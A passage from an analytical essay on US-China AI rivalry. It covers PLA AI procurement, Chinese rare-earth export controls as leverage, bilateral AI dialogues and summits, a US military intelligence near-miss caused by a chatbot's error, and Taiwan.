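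CSET researchers later examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that the PLA and its suppliers awarded in 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organizations won at least one. State-owned defence companies won the most, but about three quarters of the 338 organizations with two or more contracts were firms that declared no state ownership, many of them young. The PLA was drawing on the commercial AI industry, as its leaders had long wanted.

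This evidence does not show that the controls made the PLA buy more AI. The two large samples cover different periods and use different collection methods, so the higher count in the later one does not measure growth. Both leave out secret contracts, and a contract does not show whether the equipment works. Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models, which suggests that the PLA adopts good Chinese software quickly once it exists. Repeating the count of 97 chips with contracts from after 2022 would give better evidence of the controls' effect than any of these findings.

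### Rare earths as leverage

China's most effective response to American pressure has been to restrict its own exports. It refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also produces most of the gallium and germanium used in some chips.

| American step | Chinese step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| First chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports, announced 3 July 2023 | Nearly nine months |
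| Tighter chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | One day |
| New tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Two days |
| Restrictions extended to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, 29 September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | Ten days |

The first two Chinese steps are the clearest responses to the chip controls. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the rare-earth controls of April 2025 were a response to tariffs, so they should not be counted as a reaction to American strength in AI. But China imposed the October controls after the United States tightened its export restrictions, and they got the United States to suspend an export control. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, each side agreed to suspend its newest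 measures for a year.

In AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the former American trade official Jeff Moon says Trump's behaviour changed because "punching down was no longer possible" once Beijing had cut off critical minerals. The threat was fast, credible because China had already carried it out, and unlikely to lead to war. By Cunningham's tests of speed and credibility, it did better than most of the weapons China could have used.

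China has kept some of this leverage. In September 2026 the White House was still asking for shipments to return to "appropriate levels", and AsiaOne reported in November that they remained far below their level before the trade war escalated. The leverage will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, but that takes years. Restricting shipments cannot give China better AI, but it can discourage American attempts to widen the gap as long as the United States minds the shortage more than it values its controls.

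### Talks on AI and the ship in the Middle East

There is much less evidence of Chinese restraint. The PLA has held large exercises around Taiwan since 2022, most recently in December 2025. If American strength in AI had made China more cautious, Beijing might instead have eased its military pressure on the island or accepted limits it had previously refused. The only evidence of restraint is a series of talks.

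American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific military commitment on AI the two governments have made, but there is no sign that either gave up anything to make it. China had declined two months earlier to endorse a broader document on military AI at a conference in Seoul.

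Under Trump the talks moved into trade and summit diplomacy. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither side's summary of the meeting mentioned their competition over technology. The first session of the dialogue took place in September within the trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

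Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The published terms do not limit what either country may build or deploy.

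A week before the summit's results came out, an alarming AI incident had become public. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the ship's cargo, and then used AI to write up the result. The chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer check exposed the mistake.

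The incident was an American error involving a Chinese ship, not a clash between the two countries' AI systems. It provides some evidence of how Chinese experts regard American military AI, but less of how their government does. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes two of these experts. Shen Yi of Fudan University says AI appeals to the American military because it speeds up analysis and targeting, but that it is dangerous to put speed before checking. He wants ways to stop technical failures from turning into crises, without either side sharing its military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, makes the more basic point that large models still generate false information.

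Both experts describe American military AI as hasty and unreliable, which is a reason for a hotline, rather than as an advantage that China should defer to. That description is also convenient for a state newspaper to publish the week before a summit. The incident can't explain the AI talks, because the leaders had already agreed to them in May.

### Taiwan and playing for time

The September visit produced no agreement on Taiwan, and the island is not among the eight outcomes. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* noted the same omission after the May summit. But according to the Chinese statement quoted by AP, Xi told Trump in September that he hoped the United States would "adhere to the correct position of opposing" Taiwanese independence. Taiwan's foreign ministry said the statement distorted the facts.

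In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again pressed Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If that account is accurate, Xi asked Trump to oppose independence, and Trump only repeated the formula Clinton had used in Shanghai in 1998.

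In practice, China got something more valuable when Trump paused a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan after visiting Beijing in May. AsiaOne quotes Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thinks China gained "strategic space" from the year's summits, on Taiwan and through an easing of the technology embargo. The easing looks less secure, since the new chip rule came into force on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Even so, the United States, which had the better AI throughout 2025 and 2026, was at least as accommodating as China on Taiwan and trade.

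This shows that a country can be months ahead in AI and far ahead in chips without getting any visible deference from China. An AI lead could still have deterrent value. Trump was not trying to use one to change China's behaviour towards Taiwan, and he had other concerns, including rare earths, farm exports and a war in Iran that was using up American weapons.

China has also been patient in negotiations. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, told AsiaOne that Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that China had learned to keep its promises step by step. Delay makes sense for a country that expects its position to improve. In Washington Xi described competition as "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle", and rejected the idea that one side must win. He would have had reason to say this even if he privately feared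 an American breakthrough. So far, though, his government has behaved as if it has time to build its own chips, and nothing in the public record suggests that it has prepared to strike before an American lead matures.
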